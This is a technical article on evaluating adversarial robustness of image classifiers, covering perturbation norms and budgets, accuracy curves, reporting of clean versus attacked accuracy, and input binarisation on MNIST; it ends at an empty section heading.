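| Classifier | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 (%) | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 (%) | ℓ0, 12 pixels (%) | Median ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 | 0.08 |
| Network with binarisation | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 | 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 22 | 53 | 34 | 0.19 |
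| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 | 0.44 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 | 0.23 |

A different classifier leads under each norm. The adversarially trained network has the best score under ℓ∞ at ε = 0.3 but the worst under ℓ0. Changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half of the images, compared with nine for the undefended network. ABS scores 80% under ℓ2 but 8% under ℓ∞, so an evaluator who tested only under ℓ∞ would probably have rejected it.

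The ranking also changes within the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network has 88% accuracy and Binary ABS has 77%. At ε = 0.35, the network's accuracy must be 50% or lower, because its median distance is 0.34, while Binary ABS is still above 50%, because its median is 0.44. Schott and colleagues plotted the full curves and found that a budget of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS. They attributed the network's lead at 0.3 to the choice of budget, since Mądry and colleagues had trained it for exactly that value.

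The ℓ2 results depended heavily on the attack. The adversarially trained network kept 88% accuracy under an iterative gradient attack, but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5 for their network, while Schott and colleagues got 1.4. An attack that works well in one norm may be far too weak in another, so evaluators have to check attack strength separately for every norm.

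ABS itself did not carry over easily to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean test images correctly.

### Robustness to several norms at once

A real attacker can use whichever norm works best against the classifier. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh asked whether adversarial training could protect against several norms at once. They set budgets of ε = 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 10 lets the attacker turn ten pixels from black to white.

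They trained one network against each norm and two against all three. The "average" network trained on the perturbed images from all three attacks, and the "maximum" network trained only on whichever of the three images produced the highest loss. The last column below gives accuracy on 1,000 test digits, counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in every norm.

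| Training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ1 (%) | ℓ2 (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Against ℓ1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, average | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, maximum | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

A single network that matched the specialists in every norm could have an accuracy of at most 71.8% against all three, the lowest of the specialists' own scores. The better of the two combined networks reached 52.4%. It also misclassified 2.8% of clean digits, compared with 0.6% for the undefended network, which is a noticeable increase on an image set as easy as MNIST.

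Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh looked inside the network trained against ℓ∞ and found that its first layer had learned threshold filters, of the form:

output = max(0, a(x − ε)), with a positive

A black pixel that rises by less than ε produces an output of zero, so the filter discards ℓ∞ perturbations of the background. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker can push a few pixels well past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so PGD cannot use it to find these larger changes. The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was therefore high against gradient attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ2 but fell sharply against attacks that need only the predicted label. The networks trained against all three norms also learned to threshold their inputs, because their training also used gradient attacks.

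Robustness to one norm may also conflict more fundamentally with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh analysed an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class, while many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it but together also reveal it. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature enough to reverse its correlation with the class, but can barely move the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature, but barely change the sum of the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for suitable budgets, no classifier's average error over the two attacks can be below one half, the error from always giving the same answer. Handwritten digits do not have this structure, so the proof shows how such a conflict can arise, but not that it exists for MNIST.

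Some attacks lie outside these norms. When Tramèr and Boneh shifted digits by up to 3 pixels and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, the accuracy of a network trained against ℓ∞ noise fell to 0.2%. A network trained against both ℓ∞ noise and these movements had an accuracy of 83.8% when the attacker could choose either one for each image, but 62.6% when the attacker could mix them, for instance with half the rotation and half the noise.

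### Curves that cross

Schott and colleagues compared very different kinds of classifier, but similar defences can also swap ranks. Dong and colleagues found a clear case among the eight models they tested on CIFAR-10, between one trained with PGD, following Mądry and colleagues, and one trained with TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced TRADES, which adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of an image. Both models were designed for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and Dong and colleagues confirm in an appendix that both use the Wide ResNet-34-10 architecture, so the comparison is about as even as one between published models can be.

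| Budget ε | PGD training | TRADES | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 87.3% | 84.9% | PGD training |
| 8/255 = 0.031 | 48.3% | 56.8% | TRADES |
| 0.05 | on the curve only | on the curve only | TRADES |
| 0.15 | on the curve only | on the curve only | PGD training |

The figures at 8/255 are for BIM, an attack closely related to PGD. The two models swap places in accuracy twice, once between 0 and 8/255 and again between 0.05 and 0.15. The second swap probably matters less in practice, because 0.15 is nearly five times the budget that either model was trained for. The first matters a good deal, because a user who expects few attacks may prefer the model that is 2.4 points more accurate on clean images, and a table with only the 8/255 row would not show that advantage.

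Scionis and colleagues looked for crossing curves among 30 newer defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. Under ℓ∞, they observed only one pair of curves that crossed above the reference budget, both for ImageNet defences. The norm therefore affects how misleading a ranking at one budget can be. Evaluators still have to plot the curves, because nobody can know in advance whether two of them will cross.

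### When training and test budgets differ

Adversarial training teaches the network to resist only perturbations within the training budget. An attacker with a larger budget can produce kinds of images that were absent from training. If the training budget is larger than the attacker's, the network is needlessly trained on perturbations the attacker can't make, which may reduce its accuracy on clean images.

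Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, measured this on MNIST. Kubeflow is a software platform for training and running machine-learning models. Their system checks the accuracy of a running classifier and automatically starts adversarial training if accuracy drops by more than 5%. They continued training an ordinary network on PGD images at one of several budgets, then attacked each retrained network with FGSM, using that network's own gradients.

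| Attack ε | Training ε | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) | Clean accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 64.36 | 89.66 | 99.37 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 64.36 | 92.42 | 99.18 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 64.36 | 92.66 | 98.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 48.36 | 87.36 | 99.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 48.36 | 88.57 | 98.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 48.36 | 88.47 | 98.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 33.43 | 83.01 | 99.00 |
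| 0.25 | 0.25 | 33.43 | 83.27 | 98.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 33.43 | 82.22 | 98.55 |

Bouras and colleagues conclude that the training budget should equal the attack budget or slightly exceed it. The figures support matching the attack budget but not exceeding it. A smaller training budget lowers accuracy under attack by 0.3 to 2.8 points, while a larger one raises it by 0.2 points in one case and lowers it by 0.1 and 1.1 points in the other two. Clean accuracy falls slightly with every increase in the training budget.

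Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence for even these modest differences. FGSM was the only test attack, although PGD usually does more damage at the same budget. The training attack took 20 steps of 0.01, like the PGD attack of Hummel and colleagues, which is too few to raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.25 or 0.30. Networks "trained at 0.30" therefore trained mostly on perturbations weaker than 0.30, which may be why the largest training budget brought no benefit. A fair repeat would scale the step size with the budget and test with a long PGD run.

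Training and testing with attacks in different norms lowers accuracy far more than these small differences in attack size. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network was 91.1% accurate against attacks in its own norm and about 12% accurate against attacks in the other two. A report of adversarial training should therefore state the norm, ε, step size and number of steps of both the training and test attacks.

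### Perturbations that change the digit

A larger budget makes the test harder, but a large enough one lets an attacker change the correct label, for example by turning a 3 into an 8. A classifier that still answers "3" is then wrong, although the usual calculation of attacked accuracy counts it as right because it uses the original label.

At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise the black background to 0.3 and lower the white strokes to 0.7, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.4. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can remove the contrast entirely. Under the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an attacker can only reduce the contrast between black and white to about 0.94.

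Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether people would change their answers within the budgets in common use. They call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the model's answer has not. To make one, they took a test digit and searched the training images for the closest match from a different class, after allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. They then moved the test digit towards that match:

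- Under ℓ∞, they moved every pixel towards the match by at most 0.3. They chose promising pairs of digits, such as a 1 with a 7 or a 4.
- Under ℓ0, they copied only groups of pixels that differed strongly between the two images. They tried every combination of groups and used a generative network to pick out convincing digits. This changed 25.9 pixels on average.

Forty people then labelled the digits. Half of the images each person saw were unaltered, and at least 90% of the labellers got every one of those right. The results for the altered images were as follows, with 100 images under each norm and agreement by at least 70% of the people who saw the image:

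| Norm | Agreed on a new digit | Agreed on the original digit | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 14 | 74 | 12 |
| ℓ0 | 48 | 34 | 18 |

Jacobsen and colleagues also give success rates of 21% for ℓ∞ and 55% for ℓ0. These rates are higher, apparently because the most common answer counts even when fewer than 70% of people gave it.

A perturbation within the customary budget changed what people saw on between 14 and 21 of 100 digits. A better attack would probably raise the count, since the ℓ∞ method was the simpler of the two. A perfect score at ε = 0.3 is not a sensible goal, because a classifier would have to keep the old label on all of these images to get one.

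This is consistent with what Goodfellow and colleagues observed about legibility. They studied perturbations meant to fool a network, which look like noise to a person, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues used a similar budget to redraw the digit.

They then tested six classifiers on the successful images, including both versions of ABS and networks trained with PGD. Under ℓ∞, five of the six never matched the human label, and the sixth matched it on one image. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that training for robustness makes this kind of error more likely. Their ℓ∞ results cannot support this, because the undefended network also got every image wrong. The ℓ0 results give some support, since a network built for ℓ0 robustness matched the human label on 38% of the images, against 54% for the undefended network. But ABS, which is also robust under ℓ0, matched it on 58%. This comparison used only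 55 images, so the four-point gap between ABS and the undefended network is about two images.

Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digit classes much easier to turn into each other than others, so a budget that is safe for one image may be too large for another. On photographs, too, the norm is an unreliable guide to whether a perturbation changes what the picture shows. In their ImageNet example, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 24.3 was almost invisible, while one of 23.2 removed the tennis ball that gave the picture its label.

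### Fixing the budget before the test

The evaluator should start with what the attacker can do. Suppose an attacker can add pen marks to a handwritten postcode before a system scans it. The attacker can then change a few pixels completely but can't touch the rest, so an ℓ0 budget of a dozen pixels fits much better than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. An attacker who alters the scanned file can change every pixel a little, so an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget makes more sense. If nobody has a particular attacker in mind, the customary budget is reasonable because it allows comparison with earlier work, but the report should give this reason.

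The next step is to check that the budget is not too large. The evaluator can apply the method of Jacobsen and colleagues to about a hundred images and ask several people to label the results. If many labels change, the budget is too large for the usual calculation of accuracy. Random noise cannot replace this method, because people can read a digit through a lot of noise.

The evaluator should write down the norm, budget and pixel scale before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the budget at which the new defence looks best. A small change in budget can alter the comparison considerably, since a lead of 11 points at 0.3 can vanish by 0.35.

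### The full curve and the smallest perturbation

Dong and colleagues strongly advise researchers to report accuracy as a curve over many budgets. The curve should start at a budget of zero, where it gives clean accuracy, and continue until accuracy reaches zero. It should include the budget chosen to fit the threat, the customary budget and the training budget of each defence. A minimum-norm attack can produce the whole curve at once, which avoids running PGD separately at every budget.

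A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB in AutoAttack, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the model misclassifies x + δ

Every pixel of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1. Scionis and colleagues describe a version based on APGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack. This version uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest error, then searches within that radius. If it finds an error, it shrinks the radius to look for a closer one; otherwise, it widens the radius. It returns the shortest successful perturbation, whose length we call d(x). If the model already misclassifies x, d(x) is zero.

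The accuracy at budget ε is then the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. If five images have distances of 0, 0.08, 0.19, 0.33 and 0.41, accuracy is 80% on clean images, 60% at ε = 0.1 and 40% at ε = 0.3, and the median distance is 0.19. The same distances give the accuracy at any other budget without another attack.

The attack may miss a shorter perturbation, so d(x) is at least the true minimum, and the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget. As with PGD, the remedy is to run several attacks. The evaluator then keeps the shortest distance found for each image, as Schott and colleagues did.

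Scionis and colleagues worked out how to share a limited amount of computation among such attacks. They counted each forward or backward pass through the model as one query and allowed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Their program started with no attacks and repeatedly spent queries on whichever attack, restart or target label lowered the curves most per query. They chose the combinations on 17 defences and tested them on the other 13, measuring how close each came to the lowest curve found by their whole pool of attacks. With 12,000 queries, the combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack on all 13 defences under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞.

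Under ℓ∞, the differences on Scionis and colleagues' measure were all smaller than one percentage point, so AutoAttack remains a sound choice there. The comparison may also make AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines, which can overstate accuracy where the true curve falls below the lines. They tested only photographs, but the method needs only a classifier and a norm, so it should work just as well on digits.

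The median distance reduces the curve to a single number without requiring a choice of budget, but networks with the same median can differ greatly in accuracy at a given budget. In the study by Schott and colleagues, the network with binarisation and the adversarially trained network both had a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.34, although their accuracies at ε = 0.3 were 64% and 88% respectively.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under a defence's curve by the area under an ideal curve. The ideal curve uses the largest distance that any tested defence achieved on each image, so the index changes when someone adds a better defence to the comparison. The index also counts accuracy at budgets far beyond the threat. On MNIST, part of a classifier's score could come from keeping its answer after the digit has changed.

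An evaluator can give the median or the index alongside the curve, and should also publish the distance found for every image so that readers can work out the accuracy at whatever budget suits their threat. If a later attack finds shorter perturbations for some images, its author can replace those distances and redraw the curve without repeating the rest of the work.

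## Reporting clean and attacked accuracy

An accuracy curve describes one model, so to judge a defence, a reader also needs the model's accuracy without it, both under attack and on clean images.

### Four numbers and a gap

A report should give at least the clean and attacked accuracy of the defended model and of an undefended model with the same architecture. Clean accuracy is the fraction of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the fraction of the same images that it classifies correctly after the evaluator alters them with an attack made for that model.

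Take an imaginary defence for CIFAR-10 as an illustration. Out of every 100 test images, the undefended model classifies 95 correctly when they are clean and none under attack. The defended model classifies 87 correctly when they are clean and 46 under attack. The clean-accuracy gap is the defended model's clean accuracy minus the undefended model's:

gap = 87 − 95 = −8 percentage points

A negative gap is the accuracy lost by adding the defence. Bunzel defines the gap in the same way for any undefended reference model, and notes that papers on robust models almost always leave the reference out. If a paper gives only a clean accuracy of 84%, the reader cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10. Bunzel thinks the omission is innocent, because researchers in this field compare new robust models with older robust ones and often use architectures that seldom appear on ordinary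 accuracy leaderboards.

The undefended model should differ from the defended one only in lacking the defence, so both need the same training images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of defences that flags every model trained on extra data, because such data clearly improves both clean and attacked accuracy. The leaderboard has no column for undefended models.

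It is tempting to merge the cost and the benefit into one score, but Bunzel refuses to, since any such score hides information. A model with accuracies of 95% clean and 40% attacked has the same average as one with 85% and 50%, and they suit different users. With all four numbers, users can do the weighing themselves. Suppose that an attacker has altered a share p of the incoming images and that every error costs the same. The imaginary defence gains 46 points on the altered images and loses 8 on the rest, so it pays off when

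46p > 8(1 − p), or p > 8/(8 + 46) = 14.8%

If an error on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 8/(8 + 460), or 1.7%. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are very rare and their consequences mild.

### The conditions of the test

*Obfuscated Gradients* gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. That is a claim about robust accuracy, so it doesn't mention any particular attack. A measurement has to. Beside the four numbers, the evaluator should state:

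- the norm, the budget and the pixel scale;
- what the attacker knows, and whether the attack is targeted;
- each attack's steps, step size, restarts and queries;
- the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them.

Carlini and colleagues also ask evaluators to explain how they chose the attack settings, which shows how far they tuned the attack to the defence. They ask researchers to release their code and the exact model they tested, since another model trained with the same code may give different results.

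### All images or only the correct ones

The imaginary defended model classifies 87 of 100 images correctly when they are clean and 46 when they are attacked, so its attacked accuracy is 46%. Some evaluators attack only the images that the model classified correctly when clean, and they would report 46/87, or 53%. The attack's success rate also depends on which images are counted. It is 41/87, or 47%, if only new errors count, and 54/100, or 54%, if the 13 images the model had already misclassified count too.

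Some papers report attacked accuracy over all test images and others only over images the classifier originally got right, as Carlini and colleagues note. The random resizing paper used the second convention for the 32.8% it reported on ImageNet. If the classifier's clean accuracy was around 78%, the figure *Obfuscated Gradients* measured for an undefended network of the same type, that would be about 26% of all images.

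Counting only the initially correct images can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A classifies 95 of 100 clean images correctly and 48 under attack, while model B classifies 80 and 46 correctly. Model A is better on both tests, but 57.5% of B's correct answers survive the attack and only 50.5% of A's, because B started with fewer. Dividing by all test images avoids this. A reader who has only the percentage of initially correct images can multiply it by the clean accuracy. For example, 53% × 87% gives 46%.

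Under this convention, an image that the model misclassifies when clean also counts as wrong under attack, because the attacker could leave it unchanged. A program that perturbs every image and counts correct answers may include a few that are correct only because the perturbation happened to fix the model's error.

A targeted attack usually counts as a success only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose. If the attacker gets the chosen label on 30 of the 87 images and some other wrong label on 8 more, the targeted success rate is 30/87, or 34%. The model labels the other 49 images correctly, so its accuracy is 56%, not the 66% left after subtracting the success rate from 100%.

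*Obfuscated Gradients* used targeted attacks with random targets on ImageNet, where mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is not a very meaningful failure. It reports both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones, so success is more impressive for the attacker, but resisting them is weaker evidence that a defence works. Designers should therefore report untargeted results to support a defence.

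An evaluator may also use targeted attacks to measure untargeted accuracy, by trying several wrong labels in turn and counting any error as a success. Croce and Hein compared the two approaches in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack. On the photograph sets, aiming one of their attacks at nine wrong labels gave a lower accuracy than five untargeted runs in 35 of 36 cases. For one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually gave the lower accuracy. A report that calls an attack "targeted" should therefore also say how many labels the attacker tried and what counted as a success.

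### The worst case for each image

An evaluator who has run several attacks should combine them image by image. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if not. There are two ways to summarise the results:

best single attack = min over a of [ mean over x of c(a, x) ]

worst case per image = mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ]

When an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, accuracy can never be higher than it is under the strongest single attack. It is lower whenever another attack fools the model on an image that the strongest one missed.

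Combining strong attacks usually lowers accuracy only slightly more than the best single attack does. In Croce and Hein's paper, a widely tested CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks in AutoAttack separately, and 44.04% under all four together. The network misclassified 24 more of the 10,000 images under the combination than under the best single attack.

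Averaging over attacks is a worse mistake. On another CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, accuracy under the four attacks ranged from 43.50% to 57.07% and averaged 48.59%, while the worst-case accuracy was 43.48%. Adding a weak attack raises the average without making the model any safer. Croce and colleagues list averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

Combining attacks by image also gives each defence a single worst-case accuracy. Two defences can then be compared even when defence A does better under one attack and defence B under another, provided that both faced the same norm and budget. Carlini and colleagues consider such split results useless on their own, especially if one of the attacks is weak.

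### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample, and another set of images from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. In percentage points, the margins are:

| Test images | At 90% accuracy | At 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 | ±9.8 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±3.1 |
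| 10,000 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 |

Attacked accuracy tends to be closer to 50% than clean accuracy, so measuring it to the same precision takes more images. But attacking an image takes far longer than classifying it. Both *Obfuscated Gradients* and the AutoAttack paper used the whole test set for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 images for ImageNet. An evaluator who attacks a subset should choose it at random before the test and measure clean accuracy on the same images.

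The formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model classifies none of 1,000 attacked images correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true accuracy could still be as high as about 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

When two models are tested on the same images, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is often smaller than it would be if the scores were independent, because only the images on which the models disagree affect the difference. Suppose both score about 90% on 1,000 images, with model A alone correct on 30 and model B alone correct on 10. A leads by 2 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of ±2.6 points, so the lead could be chance, but using the 40 disagreements gives ±1.2, so it probably isn't. Readers can do this calculation only if the evaluator publishes each model's result for every image.

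These margins do not account for weak attacks, which make attacked accuracy look too high however many images are tested. They also exclude randomness in the attack and in training. Hummel and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.07 points across PGD runs from five random starts, compared with a sampling margin of ±0.9 points for their accuracy of 32.47%. They trained only one network, so they could not measure how much accuracy varies between training runs.

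### Defences that use randomness

A defence that randomly resizes the image or switches off parts of the network may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Robust accuracy then needs a new definition, which is one reason Croce and colleagues kept such defences off their leaderboard.

The evaluator should run each image several times, clean and attacked, with fresh random draws that the attacker has not seen. The report should give the number of runs and the rule for turning them into a score. The rule can matter more than the defence. Suppose that the model gets an attacked image right on one run in five, and the evaluator makes ten runs:

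- Averaged over the runs, the image contributes 0.2 to the accuracy.
- If one correct answer in ten is enough, the chance that the image counts as correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.
- If all ten answers have to be correct, the chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

*Obfuscated Gradients* used the second rule, which counts an image as correctly classified if at least one answer in ten is correct, as an especially hard test for its own attacks. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, had 0% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031 by the ordinary count and just under 10% by the second rule. Random resizing had 0% accuracy even by the second rule.

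Average accuracy over repeated runs suits an attacker who gets one try. If the attacker can keep submitting the same image until the model makes an error, requiring every answer to be correct better reflects the risk. The same rule has to apply to clean images, or the clean-accuracy gap will mix two definitions of accuracy. The reported attack settings should include the number of random draws per gradient step, which was ten in the attack on stochastic activation pruning.

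### Detectors

A system with a detector can give the right label, give a wrong label or reject the image. Two accuracies cannot describe three outcomes, so the evaluator should report all of them. Here is an illustration with 100 images of each kind:

| Images | Accepted, correct label | Accepted, wrong label | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Attacked | 40 | 25 | 35 |

An author could report the second row as 40% accuracy, as 62% accuracy on accepted images, or as 75% protection if every rejection counts as a success. For the four-number report, 90% and 40% are the figures comparable with an undefended model's, because that model has to label every image. The evaluator can list the 35 rejections separately as attacks the detector stopped. But an attacker who wants the system to refuse genuine images has an easier job, and would count those rejections as successes.

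The false-positive rate, the share of clean images that the detector rejects, is 7% here. Because attacks are usually rare, even this rate can mean that most rejected images are clean. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, the detector correctly rejects 35 of them but also rejects 6,993 clean ones. The rate depends on the detector's threshold, so the evaluator should fix the threshold before the test, use it for both rows and add a curve showing the results at other thresholds. Carlini and colleagues point out that some applications can refuse a noisy but harmless image, while others have to classify it.

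### Results from different image sets

In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) warns against subtracting accuracies that come from different tests. He criticises the habit of comparing a new defence's 90% accuracy under old, fixed attacks with an older defence's 10% under adaptive attacks and claiming an 80-point improvement. He likens this to claiming that a simple network is better than a modern one because the first scores 99% on MNIST and the second 95% on CIFAR-10. The four-point difference is meaningless because MNIST is the easier task.

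The same mistake is easy to make with a table of defences. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists 55% for Defense-GAN on MNIST under an ℓ2 budget and 47% for adversarial training with PGD on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget, so the two figures don't show which defence is better. Adversarial training had 88% accuracy on MNIST in the ℓ∞ test by Schott and colleagues, but that is not a fair comparison with Defense-GAN either, because the norms differ. Ranking two defences requires running both on the same images, within the same budget and with equally thorough attacks.

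Clean-accuracy gaps are also hard to compare across image sets. A gap of −2 points triples the number of errors if the undefended model scores 99%, but increases it by only a tenth if the model scores 80%.

### A sample report, and what to do about gaps in others

The table below reports the imaginary CIFAR-10 defence in full. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Undefended model | Defended model |
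|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Wide ResNet-34-10 | Same |
| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 images | Same images, perturbed by PGD: ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Test images | All 10,000 | Same |
| **Clean accuracy** | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 87.0% ± 0.7 |
| **Attacked accuracy** | 0.0% (0 of 10,000) | 46.0% ± 1.0 |
| Clean-accuracy gap | Reference | −8.0 points |
| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, pixels from 0 to 1 | Same |
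| Attacker | White-box, untargeted | Same |
| Attacks | AutoAttack; PGD with 200 steps of 2/255 and 10 restarts | Same, run afresh on this model |
| Counting | Worst case per image, out of all test images | Same |
| Randomness, rejections | None | None |

Published papers often omit one of the four accuracies. If the undefended model's clean accuracy is missing, the reader can use a published figure for the same architecture and training data to estimate roughly how much clean accuracy the defence loses. If the undefended model's attacked accuracy is missing, the reader cannot check that the attack works. A strong attack at a customary perturbation budget normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to near zero, but an attack with few steps or unstated settings may not.

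Without the defended model's clean accuracy, readers can't tell how much accuracy the defence loses on clean images. Attacked accuracy gives only a lower bound, because it cannot exceed clean accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy under attack must have at least 90% on clean images, but one with 46% under attack could have anywhere from 46% to 100%. If the defended model's attacked accuracy is missing, or was measured only on images made to attack a different model, there is no evidence of robustness.

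The rounding test by Hummel and colleagues has both of the last two problems. They made the attacked images against the network alone, and they give no clean accuracy with rounding, so they compare the 46.56% with the undefended network's 98.63%. Rounding probably lowers accuracy on clean digits very little, but running the 10,000 clean test images through the rounding and the network once would give the exact figure.

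## Why digit images are easy to defend

The usual ℓ∞ budget on MNIST is almost ten times the one on CIFAR-10, yet adversarially trained networks keep far more of their accuracy on MNIST. This is largely because most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so a classifier can undo most of an ℓ∞ perturbation by rounding.

### Three pixels and a threshold

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports in an appendix that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at least 627 are black or white and about 47 are in the middle range, mostly along the edges of the pen strokes.

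Binarisation at 0.5 turns every pixel into a 0 or a 1. An attacker can then affect the classifier only by pushing a pixel across 0.5, which is possible only if the pixel started within ε of 0.5. At ε = 0.3 those are the pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. Here is what happens to three sample pixels:

| Original value | Values the attacker can reach | Binarised, clean | Binarised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
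| 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.75 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker can change the black pixel and the white pixel by the full budget without affecting the network's input. But raising the grey pixel by just over 0.05 turns it white, so binarisation makes this change about twenty times larger. Binarisation still helps the defender overall, because about 94% of pixels behave like the black and white ones.

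Binarisation also prevents ℓ∞ attacks from combining small changes across all the pixels, which is what makes them so effective. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.3 shifts the output by at most 0.3 × 784 = 235 times the average weight. After binarisation, the attacker can change about 47 pixels by 1 each, which shifts the output by at most 47 times the average weight.

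The protection disappears once the attacker's budget reaches ε = 0.5, which is enough to push any pixel to the threshold. Below that, the classifier may ignore changes that should alter its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues built a toy model that thresholds its input and therefore resists perturbations up to about 0.5. They then altered digits within that limit so that a person would read a different number. The threshold erased the alterations, and the model still gave the old label with high confidence. For example, an attacker could draw the missing strokes of an 8 onto a 3 in a grey of 0.49.

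Binarisation would fail on photographs because it would remove the shading and colour a classifier needs to tell a cat from a frog. On digits, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points in the comparison by Schott and colleagues. If the values in a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an attacker could flip about 6% of them with a perturbation of 8/255, no more than on MNIST with a perturbation of 0.3.

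### How well the binarised network does

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* binarised the inputs of a standard convolutional network trained without any adversarial examples. Under a white-box attack with iterative FGSM, the network misclassified at most 11.4% of the digits. This error rate was similar to that of the network Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, which required much more computation.

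The 88.6% may be too high, because the appendix does not explain how the attack handled the threshold's zero gradient. The binarised network that Schott and colleagues tested kept only 64% accuracy under their wider range of attacks at ε = 0.3. The two networks differed, so the choice of attacks may not explain the whole gap. Even 64% is very good for a defence that adds only one line of code.

The idea predates both tests. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) pointed out that handwriting software normally binarises a scan before recognition. It suggested that networks trained on "basically binary data" handle greys poorly, and that this might explain almost all the power of adversarial examples. That conclusion was far too general to draw from digits, but it has held up fairly well as an account of MNIST under ℓ∞.

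### Adversarial training finds the threshold by itself

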